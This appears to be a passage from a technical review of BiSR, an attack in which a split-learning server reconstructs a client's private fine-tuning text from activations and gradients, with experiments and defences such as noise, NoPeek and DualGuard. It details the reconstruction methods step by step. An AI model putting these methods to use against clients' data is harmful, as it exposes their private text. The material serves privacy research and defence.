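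Activations can be highly similar overall and still differ in important ways. When Chopra broke the same activations down into interpretable features, the similarity at layer 22 fell as low as 0.557. None of these measures directly tests whether an attacker can still recover the tokens, so the best evidence is how well the attack works as fine-tuning changes the model. Chen and colleagues suspect that the assumption may hold only for language models, because a comparable attack on an image model became less effective as fine-tuning continued.

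### Each token appears twice

BiSR also exploits the overlap between the input and the labels. Every token except the first serves as both, so it affects both the smashed data and the gradient. In the usual implementation, the client runs all five tokens of "the patient takes warfarin daily" through the model, again with one token per word, and leaves the prediction after the last one out of the loss. "Warfarin" is then the input at position 4 and the label at position 3. It affects row 4 of the smashed data, and row 5 through attention. As a label, it also affects row 3 of the gradient and, to a lesser extent, the rows before it.

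The overlap lets the attacker use one message to correct errors in decoding the other. This works because decoding the smashed data depends on the copy of the Bottom and decoding the gradient depends on the copy of the Top, so the two are prone to different errors.

The overlap shrinks if the client trains on question-answer pairs but computes the loss only on the answers. The question tokens then never serve as labels, so the server has to recover them from the smashed data alone.

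### A first guess from the smashed data

The opening stage trains a network to undo the Bottom. Chen and colleagues call it the Semi-white-box Forward Inversion Paradigm, or SIP. It works as follows:

1. The server freezes its pre-trained copy of the Bottom.
2. It runs auxiliary text through the copy, which produces one vector per token.
3. It trains a decoder to turn those vectors back into the tokens that produced them, using the cross-entropy loss, the same loss that language models train on.
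4. During the client's fine-tuning, it feeds the real smashed data to the decoder.

The server can make as many training examples as it needs, because it produces the activations itself from text it already has. It can do all of this before the client sends anything. During the attack, the decoder needs only one pass over the smashed data to score every token in the vocabulary at each position.

Chen and colleagues used a small decoder, a single-layer gated recurrent unit (GRU) with 256 hidden units. A GRU is a network that reads a sequence from left to right and carries a summary forward. With LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the decoder has roughly 12 million weights, less than 0.2 per cent of the number in the model under attack.

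A network this small can recover the text because the vector at each position still encodes its own token in a form that is easy to decode. Chen and colleagues traced which inputs the decoder relied on and found that it mainly used the vector at the current position and a few before it, a much narrower span than the language model uses for prediction. Even a purely linear decoder recovered most of the text. One likely reason is that each transformer block adds its result to the vector it receives, so the original embedding remains part of the sum several blocks later.

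The decoder appears to learn what particular tokens look like after the Bottom has processed them, more than a general rule for inverting the Bottom. It is therefore weaker on tokens that were rare in the auxiliary text. By default, Chen and colleagues trained it on news articles in which GPT-4 had replaced names, dates and similar details with other words. When they used this decoder on a request for HTML code, it recovered many of the tokens but garbled the code, which the later stages then repaired.

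Suppose an attacker trains the decoder on news that never mentions warfarin. Given the smashed data for the example sentence, the decoder might return "this patient takes aspirin daily". The structure is right, but the decoder has replaced warfarin with a drug from its training data and confused two common words at the start.

### Working back from the gradient to the labels

The next stage uses the gradient that the client sends for the Trunk's output. At the very end of the model, the label would be easy to read. Suppose that after "the patient takes" the model considers only three tokens and gives aspirin a probability of 0.7, warfarin 0.2 and ibuprofen 0.1. The true next token is warfarin. By the rule that *iDLG* uses for classifiers, the gradient at the output scores is the vector of probabilities p minus a label vector y with a 1 for the true token:

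(0.7, 0.2, 0.1) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1).

The gradient's only negative entry marks the label. *GDBR* (2024) rearranges the same formula into y = p − gradient, so anyone with both the probabilities and this gradient could find the label by subtraction.

The split-learning server doesn't receive this vector. The gradient first passes back through the Top, which mixes its entries together. In the simplest case, the Top is a single output layer that stores one vector for each token. With a hidden dimension of 2, let those vectors be (1, 0) for aspirin, (0, 1) for warfarin and (1, 1) for ibuprofen. The gradient at the cut is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its entry in the gradient at the scores:

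| Candidate label | Gradient at the scores | Gradient at the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.3) |
| Warfarin | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) | (0.8, −0.7) |
| Ibuprofen | (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) | (−0.2, −0.7) |

The client sends (0.8, −0.7), and the signs no longer identify the label. But the server can run the Trunk's output through its copy of the Top to get the probabilities, draw up this table, and see that only warfarin matches those values. *UnSplit* (2021), an earlier attack on split learning, infers labels similarly, by trying every possible label and keeping the one whose gradient is closest to the one received.

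Trying every label becomes infeasible when the Top contains whole transformer blocks. Attention makes the scores at later positions depend on the Trunk's output at earlier ones, so each row of the gradient mixes the error from its own position with those from all later positions. The server then has to find the labels for the whole text together, and twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations. In principle, the server could work backward one position at a time from the last label, whose row contains only its own error. But with only approximate weights for the Top, one wrong choice could distort all the tests that follow.

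BiSR searches for all the labels at once by optimisation. It represents the label at each position as a probability distribution over the vocabulary, written y′, and looks for the distributions that minimise

L(y′) = β‖g(y′) − g‖₂ + (1 − β)‖g(y′) − g‖₁.

Here g is the gradient the client sent, and g(y′) is the gradient that the pre-trained Top produces from the real Trunk output and the candidate labels. TAG combines the same two kinds of distance. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.85.

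In the example, the search starts from the decoder's guess of aspirin. The gap between (−0.2, 0.3) and (0.8, −0.7) gives a loss of about 1.50. Splitting the probability equally between aspirin and warfarin gives a gradient of (0.3, −0.2) and halves the loss to 0.75. With all the probability on warfarin, the loss is zero. Partial labels therefore let the search reduce the loss gradually, even though no real label is half aspirin and half warfarin.

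The same example shows why Not-too-far matters. Suppose the server's old copy of the Top gives probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1, slightly different from the client's. The gradient for warfarin is then (0.75, −0.65), and its loss is 0.075 instead of zero. The other two candidates still have losses above 1, so the search finds the right token. If the copy differed much more from the client's Top, a wrong token could have the lowest loss.

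The server keeps each y′ a valid distribution by adjusting an unrestricted score for every token and passing the scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. Before the softmax, it divides the scores by a temperature of 1.2, which spreads the probability a little more evenly. The starting scores come from the decoder's output. Chen and colleagues ran 18 steps of this search on LLaMA2-chat-7B and 32 on GPT2-large, while LAMP takes thousands.

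Miao, Mao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Mirage* why this problem is simpler than DLG's. DLG has to find both the input and the labels, whereas here the server already has the real input to the Top and needs only the labels. The network's activations and predicted probabilities stay fixed during the search, so moving a tenth of the probability from one token to another changes g(y′) by the same amount at any point, which may be why so few steps are enough. Each step runs only the Top, not the whole model, but still needs the derivative of a gradient.

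The server has other disadvantages compared with a federated attacker. Miao and colleagues note that it sees the gradient at only one place in the model and doesn't have the exact weights that produced it. Labels that match the gradient perfectly can also still be wrong. At each position of a LLaMA-2 text, the gradient has 4,096 numbers but the label distribution has 32,000 entries, so many different mixtures of tokens can fit equally well. The true label is a single token, and a good first guess makes the search more likely to end near it.

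Predictable tokens leave little trace in the gradient, because when the model is already almost certain of the right token, p and y are nearly equal and the error is close to zero. An attacker can still infer the client's tokens in these cases, since the labels that best fit a near-zero error are the model's own predictions, which are correct here.

After this stage, the example sentence might read "this patient takes warfarin daily". The gradient has corrected the drug name, even though that name never appeared in the auxiliary text. The first word, "this", is still wrong because the first token of a text is never a label.

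### Why the words stay in order

Word order, which the federated attacks struggled with, is easy to recover in split learning because each row of the gradient and of the Trunk's output belongs to a known position. If the attacker proposed "daily" as the label at position 3 and "warfarin" at position 4, the gradient would stop matching at both positions. LAMP's token reordering is therefore unnecessary, and when Chen and colleagues adapted LAMP to split learning, it did no better than TAG.

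Each text in a batch also has its own gradient rows, and Miao and colleagues show that changing the candidate labels of one text doesn't affect the rows of another. The texts share only one number, the count of predicted tokens by which the client divides its loss. The server can get this count from the attention mask, which marks the real tokens and the padding, and which the server must receive to run the Trunk. BiSR therefore avoids the many equivalent orderings that made batches difficult for DLG.

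This suggests that a larger batch should give little protection. But Chen and colleagues found that the matching stages worked less well as the batch grew, possibly because they had tuned the search for smaller batches.

### Fitting the smashed data

The last stage goes back to the forward message. The server looks up the embeddings of its current guess and runs them through the pre-trained Bottom. It then adjusts the embeddings until the result resembles the smashed data. If e′ stands for the candidate embeddings, f′ for the pre-trained Bottom and s for the smashed data, the server minimises

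1 − cos(f′(e′), s),

where cos is the cosine similarity. This search took 800 steps in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. At the end, the server replaces each embedding with the nearest one in the vocabulary and reads off the text.

The first row for "this patient takes warfarin daily" differs from the smashed data because the client's text began with "the". The later rows also differ slightly because attention carries information forward from the first token. The search moves the first embedding until it is closer to "the" than to any other token, and the reconstruction becomes "the patient takes warfarin daily".

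An earlier attack searched over probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which Chen and colleagues describe as difficult and unstable for large language models. Searching over embeddings reduces the unknowns per position in LLaMA-2 from 32,000 to 4,096.

Chen and colleagues also compared cosine similarity with Euclidean distance. Cosine similarity worked better and held up after fine-tuning had changed the client's weights, whereas results with Euclidean distance got worse. They attribute this to the large number of dimensions. Another reason may be that fine-tuning can change an activation's length as well as its direction. If the client's Bottom produced vectors 5 per cent longer than those from the server's copy but otherwise identical, the true text would have a cosine distance of zero but a Euclidean distance above zero.

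With exact weights, forward matching would have only one right answer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts give a transformer language model different hidden states, and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact text from those states. This doesn't guarantee that BiSR will succeed. BiSR's copy of the Bottom is slightly out of date, so even the true text doesn't reproduce the smashed data exactly. BiSR also searches among embeddings that don't correspond to any token, and one of those might fit as well as the right answer.

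Forward matching can get stuck in a local minimum, but this is less likely when it starts from a mostly correct sentence. BiSR therefore runs the decoder first, then backward matching, then forward matching, with each stage starting from the text the previous one produced. An attacker can also skip one kind of matching and apply the other directly to the decoder's output.

### Decoding through noise

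Clients can alter the smashed data before the server sees it. One defence adds random noise to each token's embedding and then replaces the result with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary, which swaps some words for similar ones. Another adds noise directly to the smashed data. A decoder trained only on clean activations reconstructs text poorly under either defence.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose adding the same kind of noise while training the decoder. The decoder still has to produce the original text, so it learns to correct for the noise. They reasoned that this should work because the language model also receives noisy activations from the Bottom and still learns from them. The closer the training noise is to the client's noise, the better the decoder performs.

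The attacker usually doesn't know how much noise the client adds. It could train separate decoders for several levels and keep whichever output reads most fluently, but it would have to guess the levels in advance and could never combine the outputs. BiSR instead uses a noise-adaptive mixture of experts. Each expert is a decoder for one noise level, and a further network, called the gate, looks at the smashed data and decides how much weight each expert should get. An output layer then turns the weighted combination into token scores. Training has two phases:

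1. With the gate frozen, each expert learns to decode activations with its own type and level of noise.
2. With the experts frozen, the gate learns from activations with randomly chosen noise, so that it gives more weight to the experts that suit each input.

To handle noise in the embeddings, Chen and colleagues used four experts. One trained on clean activations, and the others trained on activations with noise added at privacy parameters of 0.38, 0.21 and 0.08, where a lower number means more noise. If a client chose 0.30, a level no expert had trained on, the gate could blend the experts for 0.38 and 0.21.

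Smashed data is harder to learn from when the client adds noise to it directly. The server therefore runs the noisy activations through a few blocks of the Trunk before decoding them. The model adapts to the noise during fine-tuning, and the noise has less effect as the activations pass through more blocks. In the LLaMA-2 experiments, the client added noise after block 6 and the server decoded the output of block 9. Activations from deeper blocks are normally harder to decode, but here the cleaner signal makes up for the added difficulty.

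A third defence, NoPeek, changes the client's training loss instead of adding noise. The new loss penalises statistical dependence between the text and the smashed data, so the smashed data gradually reveals less as the Bottom trains. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on auxiliary text with the penalty and trained the experts on the resulting activations. To train the gate, they prepared 20 such versions of the model with random penalty strengths. Imitating NoPeek takes far more computation than adding noise, and it assumes the attacker knows the client is using NoPeek.

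The mixture of experts improves only the first guess. Forward matching still tries to match smashed data that the noise has distorted, so under heavy noise it can replace correct tokens with wrong ones. In that case, the attacker gets better results by stopping after backward matching. Noise in the forward pass doesn't change the labels, because the client still computes its loss against the original text.

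## What the BiSR experiments found

With no defence, BiSR recovered private text from three language models with ROUGE-L scores between 86.5 and 100. Chen and colleagues then tested three defences. Each lowered the scores, but the settings that lowered them most also ruined the model the client was training.

### The set-up

Chen and colleagues attacked LLaMA2-chat-7B, ChatGLM3-6B and the much smaller GPT2-large. In all three, the client held the first six blocks as the Bottom and the server held the next 21 as the Trunk. The client trained LoRA adapters on batches of two texts for at most 600 steps, and the server attacked five batches every 200 steps. If that means three rounds of attacks per run, the server attacked about 30 texts in each run. The main scores are averages over three random seeds.

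The private text came from five datasets:

- PIQA: short questions and answers about everyday tasks
- GSM8K: school mathematics problems with worked answers
- CodeAlpaca: programming requests with the resulting code
- WikiText: passages from Wikipedia
- SensiMarked: news stories with names, dates, amounts and similar details marked, where only the marked details count towards the score

By default, the attacker trained its decoder on the same kind of news stories with those details replaced, so this auxiliary text was very close to the private text in SensiMarked and less close to the private text in the other datasets.

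Chen and colleagues compared BiSR with four other attacks. TAG and LAMP search for labels that match the gradient, and EIA (Embedding Inversion Attack) searches for tokens that match the smashed data. All three normally assume that the attacker has the exact weights, so Chen and colleagues gave them the pre-trained weights instead, the same weights BiSR uses. The fourth, AE, trains a decoder using a copy of the Bottom without its pre-trained weights.

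The experiments were small in some respects. Chen and colleagues cut all texts to at most 512 tokens, and many PIQA examples are only a sentence or two. They also simulated client and server on one machine, which should make little difference to the scores because the two sides would exchange the same numbers over a network. The split favoured the client, which held 11 of LLaMA2's 32 blocks. A client with modest hardware would want to hold fewer, and both of its messages would then be easier to decode.

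### What each stage adds

These are the ROUGE-L scores on LLaMA2:

| Attack | CodeAlpaca | PIQA | GSM8K | WikiText | SensiMarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE | 60.3 | 32.6 | 42.3 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| EIA | 54.0 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| TAG | 84.9 | 77.1 | 82.4 | 74.4 | 80.2 |
| LAMP | 83.5 | 76.5 | 83.2 | 74.2 | 79.1 |
| BiSR, decoder only | 65.1 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| BiSR, decoder and backward matching | 83.0 | 89.3 | 90.8 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
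| BiSR, decoder and forward matching | 86.9 | 92.3 | 94.6 | 98.1 | 98.7 |
| BiSR, all stages | 92.6 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.6 |

The later stages matter most when the decoder's first guess is poor. The decoder had trained on news and scored only 65.1 on the code in CodeAlpaca. Backward matching raised the score to 83.0, and forward matching then raised it to 92.6. On WikiText, the decoder already scored 95.9, so the later stages had little left to correct.

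TAG scored 84.9 on CodeAlpaca, slightly more than BiSR after backward matching. Both use the same kind of gradient distance, but TAG doesn't start from a decoder's guess. Starting the gradient search from a poor guess may therefore be no better than starting without one. However, Chen and colleagues tuned the comparison attacks separately for each dataset, while BiSR used one group of settings per model.

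The pre-trained weights account for much of the decoder's success. On PIQA, the decoder scored 82.8, compared with 32.6 for AE. On CodeAlpaca the difference was only five points, probably because the unfamiliar text was a bigger obstacle there than AE's lack of pre-trained weights.

Liu and colleagues credit BiSR with pioneering attacks that combine the forward and backward messages. When the client used no defense, however, the attacker usually needed only the forward message, known as smashed data. On LLaMA2, adding backward matching to the decoder and forward matching improved recovery by 5.7 points on CodeAlpaca and 3.5 on PIQA, but by less than 1.5 on the other datasets. On GPT2-large and ChatGLM3, the improvement was never more than about a point.

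Forward matching can also make recovery worse when there is no noise. On one dataset, the attack's score on ChatGLM3 was 93.1 after backward matching and 86.5 after forward matching.

Across the five datasets, the full attack scored between 92.6 and 99.8 on GPT2-large and between 86.5 and 100 on ChatGLM3. The scores for individual datasets are less certain for these two models than for LLaMA2, whose scores above agree with a separate test of the decoder on the same datasets. For ChatGLM3, nearly identical numbers appear under different dataset names in the main results and the appendix, so at least one of the tables must have its columns in the wrong order.

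BiSR's ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores are almost the same once the columns are matched up, so nearly all the tokens it recovered were in the right order. TAG's two scores are also within about three points of each other in this setting, whereas in federated learning it recovered most of the words in a sentence but few of the word pairs.

### When the attacker has the wrong kind of text

Chen and colleagues trained the decoder on each dataset in turn and used it on the others, without the later stages. Each row in this table is the private dataset, and each column is the text the decoder trained on:

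| Private text | CodeAlpaca | GSM8K | PIQA | WikiText | News with replaced details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAlpaca | 95.8 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 55.2 | 65.0 |
| GSM8K | 70.7 | 93.9 | 74.5 | 91.4 | 85.3 |
| PIQA | 66.9 | 79.1 | 95.0 | 61.9 | 82.9 |
| WikiText | 50.4 | 60.2 | 56.2 | 91.4 | 95.8 |
| SensiMarked | 39.1 | 52.6 | 42.6 | 75.4 | 95.6 |

Chen and colleagues write that these scores are consistently above 50, but two entries in their table are lower. On the marked details in the news stories, a decoder trained on PIQA scored 42.6 and one trained on CodeAlpaca scored 39.1. The WikiText decoder also has the same score and spread, 91.4 ± 0.4, on both WikiText and GSM8K, so one of the two may be a copying error.

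The news decoder did fairly well on everything except code, and even there the later stages of the attack made up most of the difference. The code decoder did poorly on news. This fits the idea that the decoder learns to recognize particular tokens, because news uses a wide range of names and ordinary words that seldom occur in programming exercises. An attacker can easily get news articles, so a client gains little by hoping that the server has only unsuitable text.

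The marked details are what a client would most want to hide. The decoder trained on replaced details recovered the real ones with a score of 95.6, compared with 97.5 after training on the original news. It could recover a name it hadn't seen in the same story because names are built from tokens that occur in many other texts. When Chen and colleagues instead replaced every sensitive detail in the training text with a label such as "person" or "date", the score fell to 74.2.

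The drop to 74.2 shows that masking names in public text makes that text less useful to an attacker. Masking is a weak defence because an attacker can use unmasked text instead.

### Where the client cuts the model

The attack's decoder scored above 90 on the outputs of early blocks, particularly in LLaMA2 and ChatGLM3, and lower on later ones. The test favoured the attacker, because the decoder was trained on PIQA's validation set and then attacked text from PIQA's training set. The encoder models BERT-large and RoBERTa-large leaked less than the decoder models, but they are also much smaller than LLaMA2 and were being trained to classify, so architecture may not be the only reason. BiSR's backward matching wouldn't recover a classifier's input text, because the label a classifier is trained on isn't that text.

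Moving the first cut deeper into LLaMA2 lowered EIA's score from over 60 to about 20, while BiSR's decoder and forward matching declined only slightly. Chen and colleagues compared only fairly early cuts in this test, so it gives little evidence about a client that runs half the model. Gradient attacks worked better when the Top, at the other end of the model, had fewer blocks. A client can therefore gain some protection by holding more blocks at either end, but it then has to do more of the computation that split learning was meant to move to the server.

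A decoder trained on the output of one block could also recover text from the output of another. It worked best on nearby blocks, and decoders trained on deeper blocks transferred better. Using a Bottom of a different depth from the server's copy would therefore not make a client safe.

Another possible defence is to reduce the amount of information in the smashed data. Chen and colleagues trained a pair of matrices to compress each token's vector in LLaMA2 from 4,096 numbers to far fewer, then expand it again. With only 32 numbers per token, the decoder still recovered about 40 per cent of the text. At 128 numbers, its score rose above 60, while the language model improved only modestly. Compression evidently preserves a token's identity better than the information the model needs for prediction, so it would harm the model sooner than it would harm the attack.

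A more elaborate decoder also made little difference. On PIQA, a single linear layer scored 77.2, and the recurrent network that Chen and colleagues chose scored 83.5.

### Larger batches

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of batch size on GPT2-large and PIQA, with texts cut off at 128 tokens. TAG and EIA got much worse as the batch grew, and BiSR's matching stages also became less effective. The decoder was unaffected because it processes each text separately. Even at larger batch sizes, backward or forward matching still improved on the decoder's output.

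The decline on larger batches is more likely due to the search settings, which were chosen for small batches, than to gradients being averaged over the batch. The BiSR paper gives averaging as the cause, but split learning keeps each text's gradient rows separate. The paper also notes that running more steps on large batches could make the results worse.

Later results also suggest that larger batches aren't a reliable defence. Miao and colleagues ran BiSR with backward matching only, on batches of eight, using the same numbers of Bottom and Top blocks. It scored between 98 and 100 on CodeAlpaca, PIQA and GSM8K with Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. In the original experiments, it scored between 83.0 and 90.8 on those datasets with LLaMA2 and batches of two. The later experiments also differed in other ways, including a larger decoder, but the bigger batches didn't prevent the attack.

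### After long fine-tuning

BiSR depends on the client's layers staying close to their pre-trained versions. To test this, Chen and colleagues first trained LLaMA2's Bottom and Top on CodeAlpaca for up to 24,000 steps. The client then fine-tuned on PIQA while the server attacked using its copies from before the CodeAlpaca training.

| Attack | No earlier steps | 4,800 | 14,400 | 24,000 | Vicuna |
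|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAG | 75.4 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| BiSR, decoder only | 80.5 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| BiSR, decoder and backward matching | 88.3 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 89.4 |
| BiSR, all stages | 93.2 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 96.5 |

In the last column, the client used Vicuna-v1.5-7B, which other developers had fine-tuned from LLaMA2. The server still used LLaMA2's weights, and BiSR scored 96.5.

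BiSR did not decline, but TAG lost nearly six points in the first 4,800 steps and didn't recover them on LLaMA2. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that none of the attacks declined. They also report that the size of the LoRA adapters grew from 19.6 to 32.9. This is weaker evidence than the attack scores, because adapter size is only a rough guide to how much the model changed. One of the two adapter matrices usually starts with random values, so it has some size before training begins.

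Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, introduces another difference between the models. It had little effect on the full attack. BiSR scored 96.0 on the unquantised LLaMA2, 95.5 at 8 bits and 96.8 at 4 bits. Over the same range, the model's perplexity on PIQA rose from 14.9 to 20.3, so quantisation would make the client's model worse without improving privacy.

Chen and colleagues trained a decoder on the sixth layer of ViT-large, an image model, and attacked the model while fine-tuning it to classify dogs. The reconstructed images got much worse as fine-tuning continued, whereas a similar attack on RoBERTa-large, a text model, showed no notable decline after two epochs. One model of each kind isn't enough to establish a general rule, and the experiments used different decoders and measures. Text reconstruction may be less sensitive to fine-tuning because a small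 shift in an activation can leave the same token as the best match, but will usually change some pixels in a reconstructed image.

### Embedding noise

The first defence, which swaps some of the client's words for similar ones, aims for dχ-privacy, a relaxed form of differential privacy in which the protection depends on how far apart two inputs are. If M is the noisy procedure, x and x′ are two tokens, and d is the distance between their embeddings, then for any set S of possible outputs

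Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Words with similar embeddings should therefore be hard to tell apart, while unrelated words can remain distinguishable. A lower ε means more noise. Chen and colleagues report ε divided by the hidden dimension, which is 4,096 in LLaMA2, so their strongest setting of 0.10 corresponds to an ε of about 410. At that setting, the formula allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about 60 for two embeddings 0.01 apart, and by a factor of e⁴¹⁰ for embeddings 1 apart. The second factor is too large to guarantee anything in practice, so any protection has to come from the noise's actual effect on the attack.

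The results below are for LLaMA2 on PIQA. Without a defence, the 8-bit model had a perplexity of 15.7. "Decoder" here means the mixture of experts that BiSR uses against noise.

| Setting | Perplexity | TAG | Decoder | With backward matching | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 31.8 | 74.0 | 81.0 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| 0.35 | 37.7 | 73.3 | 80.9 | 85.6 | 89.8 |
| 0.30 | 57.0 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
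| 0.25 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 77.4 | 83.9 | 79.8 |
| 0.20 | 48.4 | 68.6 | 72.6 | 81.7 | 67.7 |
| 0.15 | 47.5 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 79.2 | 58.6 |
| 0.10 | 138.9 | 63.2 | 52.3 | 72.3 | 42.3 |

Even the weakest noise doubled the model's perplexity, but BiSR still scored 91.1. At the strongest setting the model was close to useless, yet backward matching recovered text with a score of 72.3. Perplexity didn't rise steadily with the noise, so the figures in the middle of the table are only a rough measure of how much the noise harmed the model.

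Forward matching helped at settings down to 0.30 but made the results worse at 0.25. At 0.20, it left the text worse than the decoder's first guess. A real attacker would have to decide whether to skip this stage without seeing these scores.

The mixture of experts greatly improved the first guess. At 0.10 it scored 52.3, compared with 28.3 for a decoder trained only on clean activations.

### Noise on the smashed data

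The second defence limits the size of the smashed data and adds noise to it just before it leaves the client. Chen and colleagues fixed the size limit at 2,000 and report ε divided by that limit, so their settings of 7.0 to 4.0 correspond to an ε of 14,000 to 8,000. Differential privacy guarantees are generally meaningful only when ε is thousands of times smaller, so this noise also provides no useful guarantee.

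| Setting | Perplexity | TAG | Decoder | With backward matching | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 31.8 | 67.1 | 55.1 | 76.3 | 67.9 |
| 6.5 | 35.4 | 66.7 | 52.1 | 74.4 | 65.9 |
| 6.0 | 40.2 | 65.7 | 49.1 | 72.3 | 63.4 |
| 5.5 | 49.4 | 63.0 | 45.8 | 68.5 | 58.9 |
| 5.0 | 68.2 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 65.0 | 55.6 |
| 4.5 | 112.7 | 60.8 | 33.6 | 61.4 | 52.4 |
| 4.0 | 269.1 | 60.8 | 26.7 | 56.4 | 48.1 |

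This defense protected the client's text better than embedding noise did for the same loss in model quality. At a perplexity of 31.8, the best version of BiSR scored 76.3 against it and 91.1 against embedding noise. But a score of 76.3 still means the server recovered most of the text, even though the model was already much worse than an undefended one.

Forward matching lowered BiSR's scores at every setting, and with it BiSR scored below plain TAG at 6.5 and below. With backward matching only, BiSR stayed ahead until the strongest setting, 4.0, where TAG scored 60.8 and BiSR 56.4. TAG's scores and their spreads are identical to two decimal places at 4.5 and 4.0, so one may be a copying error, which makes TAG's lead at 4.0 less certain.

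### NoPeek

NoPeek adds a training penalty based on the distance correlation between the text and the smashed data. This statistic compares the distances between inputs in a batch with the distances between their activations, and it is high when similar inputs produce similar activations. Calculating it requires several texts, so Chen and colleagues raised the batch size to six. They used GPT2-large on PIQA and attacked every 1,200 steps, which gave the penalty time to take effect. A higher NoPeek setting means a stronger penalty.

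| Setting | Perplexity | TAG | Decoder | With backward matching | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 66.0 | 63.7 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| 30 | 9.9 | 63.9 | 56.3 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
| 50 | 30.3 | 63.0 | 48.1 | 64.6 | 61.3 |
| 70 | 51.4 | 62.8 | 39.5 | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| 90 | 60.0 | 53.1 | 28.9 | 41.7 | 40.9 |
| 110 | 82.5 | 53.2 | 20.6 | 35.6 | 34.0 |
| 130 | 93.1 | 54.8 | 17.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |

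NoPeek reduced BiSR's scores more than either kind of noise did, but like the noise, it also made the model much worse. Raising the NoPeek setting from 10 to 50 increased perplexity almost sixfold and lowered the score after backward matching from 81.4 to 64.6. Chen and colleagues give no perplexity for GPT2-large without NoPeek, so it is unclear how much the mildest setting harmed the model.

At NoPeek settings of 70 and above, plain TAG did better than any version of BiSR. At 130 it scored 54.8, more than 20 points ahead. BiSR starts its gradient search from the decoder's guess, which was mostly wrong at these settings, and a few dozen steps may have been too few to correct it. A server could run both attacks and keep the labels whose gradient is closer to the one it received, so the scores for BiSR alone overstate how well strong NoPeek settings protect the client.

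### The message left unprotected

All three defences act on the forward path, and the client returns the gradient without added noise. TAG's scores fell as the defences got stronger, possibly because the client's Top was adapting to unusual inputs and moving away from the server's copy. But the scores never fell below 53, even when the model was no longer useful.

Jin and colleagues argue that forward noise is bound to fail for language models. The server can run the Trunk's output through its copy of the Top to predict the next token, which is also the label. Fine-tuning is meant to make this prediction more accurate, so noise strong enough to make the server's predictions useless would also keep the training from working.

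The argument explains why privacy and usefulness are hard to separate, but the model's predictions alone wouldn't reveal most of a text. At a perplexity of 15.7, the model typically gives the true next token a probability of only about 6 per cent. The returned gradient reveals more because it contains the correction to the model's prediction, which is why TAG could still score about 60 when the model's perplexity had reached 269.

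Chen and colleagues didn't test noise or any other alteration of the returned gradient in their main experiments or appendices. The omission matters for anyone judging a defence by its effect on the smashed data. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* describes training runs that passed a privacy check on the forward messages but failed the same check once it included the returned gradient. The leak was small, about one more token in a hundred than a constant guess would recover. Miao and colleagues have since tested BiSR's backward matching against pruning, dropout and noise applied to the gradient.

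## Attacks and defences in split fine-tuning since BiSR

A defence in split learning that protects only the smashed data or only the returned gradient leaves the text recoverable from the other. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DualGuard*, measured this by running five attacks on GPT2-large, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-1.5B while fine-tuning each on four datasets. The ROUGE-L scores below are averages over the twelve combinations:

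| Attack | No defence | Noise on smashed data | Noise on gradient | DualGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiSR's decoder alone | 83.0 | 16.7 | 83.8 | 1.6 |
| TAG | 85.7 | 81.3 | 0.6 | 14.2 |
| LAMP | 86.2 | 81.3 | 0.9 | 16.6 |
| BiSR | 79.0 | 56.0 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Pre-trained Top alone | 79.2 | 65.0 | 66.6 | 1.2 |

The attack in the last row reads off the tokens that the server's copy of the Top predicts. It needs no gradient, which shows that the model's predictions alone can reveal most of a text. This can happen even when perplexity is high, because a few very surprising tokens can raise the average loss while the model predicts most of the others correctly.

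The scores in BiSR's row understate the danger, because a real attacker could stop after the decoder. With noise on the gradient, BiSR scored 6.7 even though its decoder had scored 83.8, presumably because gradient matching replaced correct tokens with ones that fitted the noise. The best attack in each combination scored an average of 90.3 with no defence, 82.9 with noise on the smashed data, 85.5 with noise on the gradient and 16.7 with DualGuard.

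### DualGuard: moving the client's layers

All five attacks rely on the Not-too-far assumption, that the client's layers stay close to their pre-trained versions. DualGuard makes that assumption false before the server receives anything:

1. The client connects its Bottom and Top through a small three-layer network that stands in for the Trunk, and trains them on its own machine for two epochs.
2. It freezes the Bottom and begins normal split fine-tuning with the server.
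3. During this fine-tuning, it adds a penalty to the loss that keeps the Top away from its pre-trained state.

The local warm-up minimises

L_task + 40/L_dec + 80/L_pre.

Here L_task is the ordinary next-token loss, L_dec is the error of a BiSR-type decoder on the client's smashed data, and L_pre is the error of the pre-trained Top in predicting the client's tokens. L_dec and L_pre are in denominators, so the client lowers its loss by increasing both attacks' errors. For example, raising L_dec from 0.5 to 8 cuts the L_dec term from 80 to 5.

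The penalty is needed during fine-tuning because the Trunk has many more layers than the Top and was pre-trained to work with the original Top, so training them together pulls the Top back toward its original version. When the pre-trained Top was used to recover CodeAlpaca text from Qwen2-1.5B, the score was 85 without the penalty and 1 with it.

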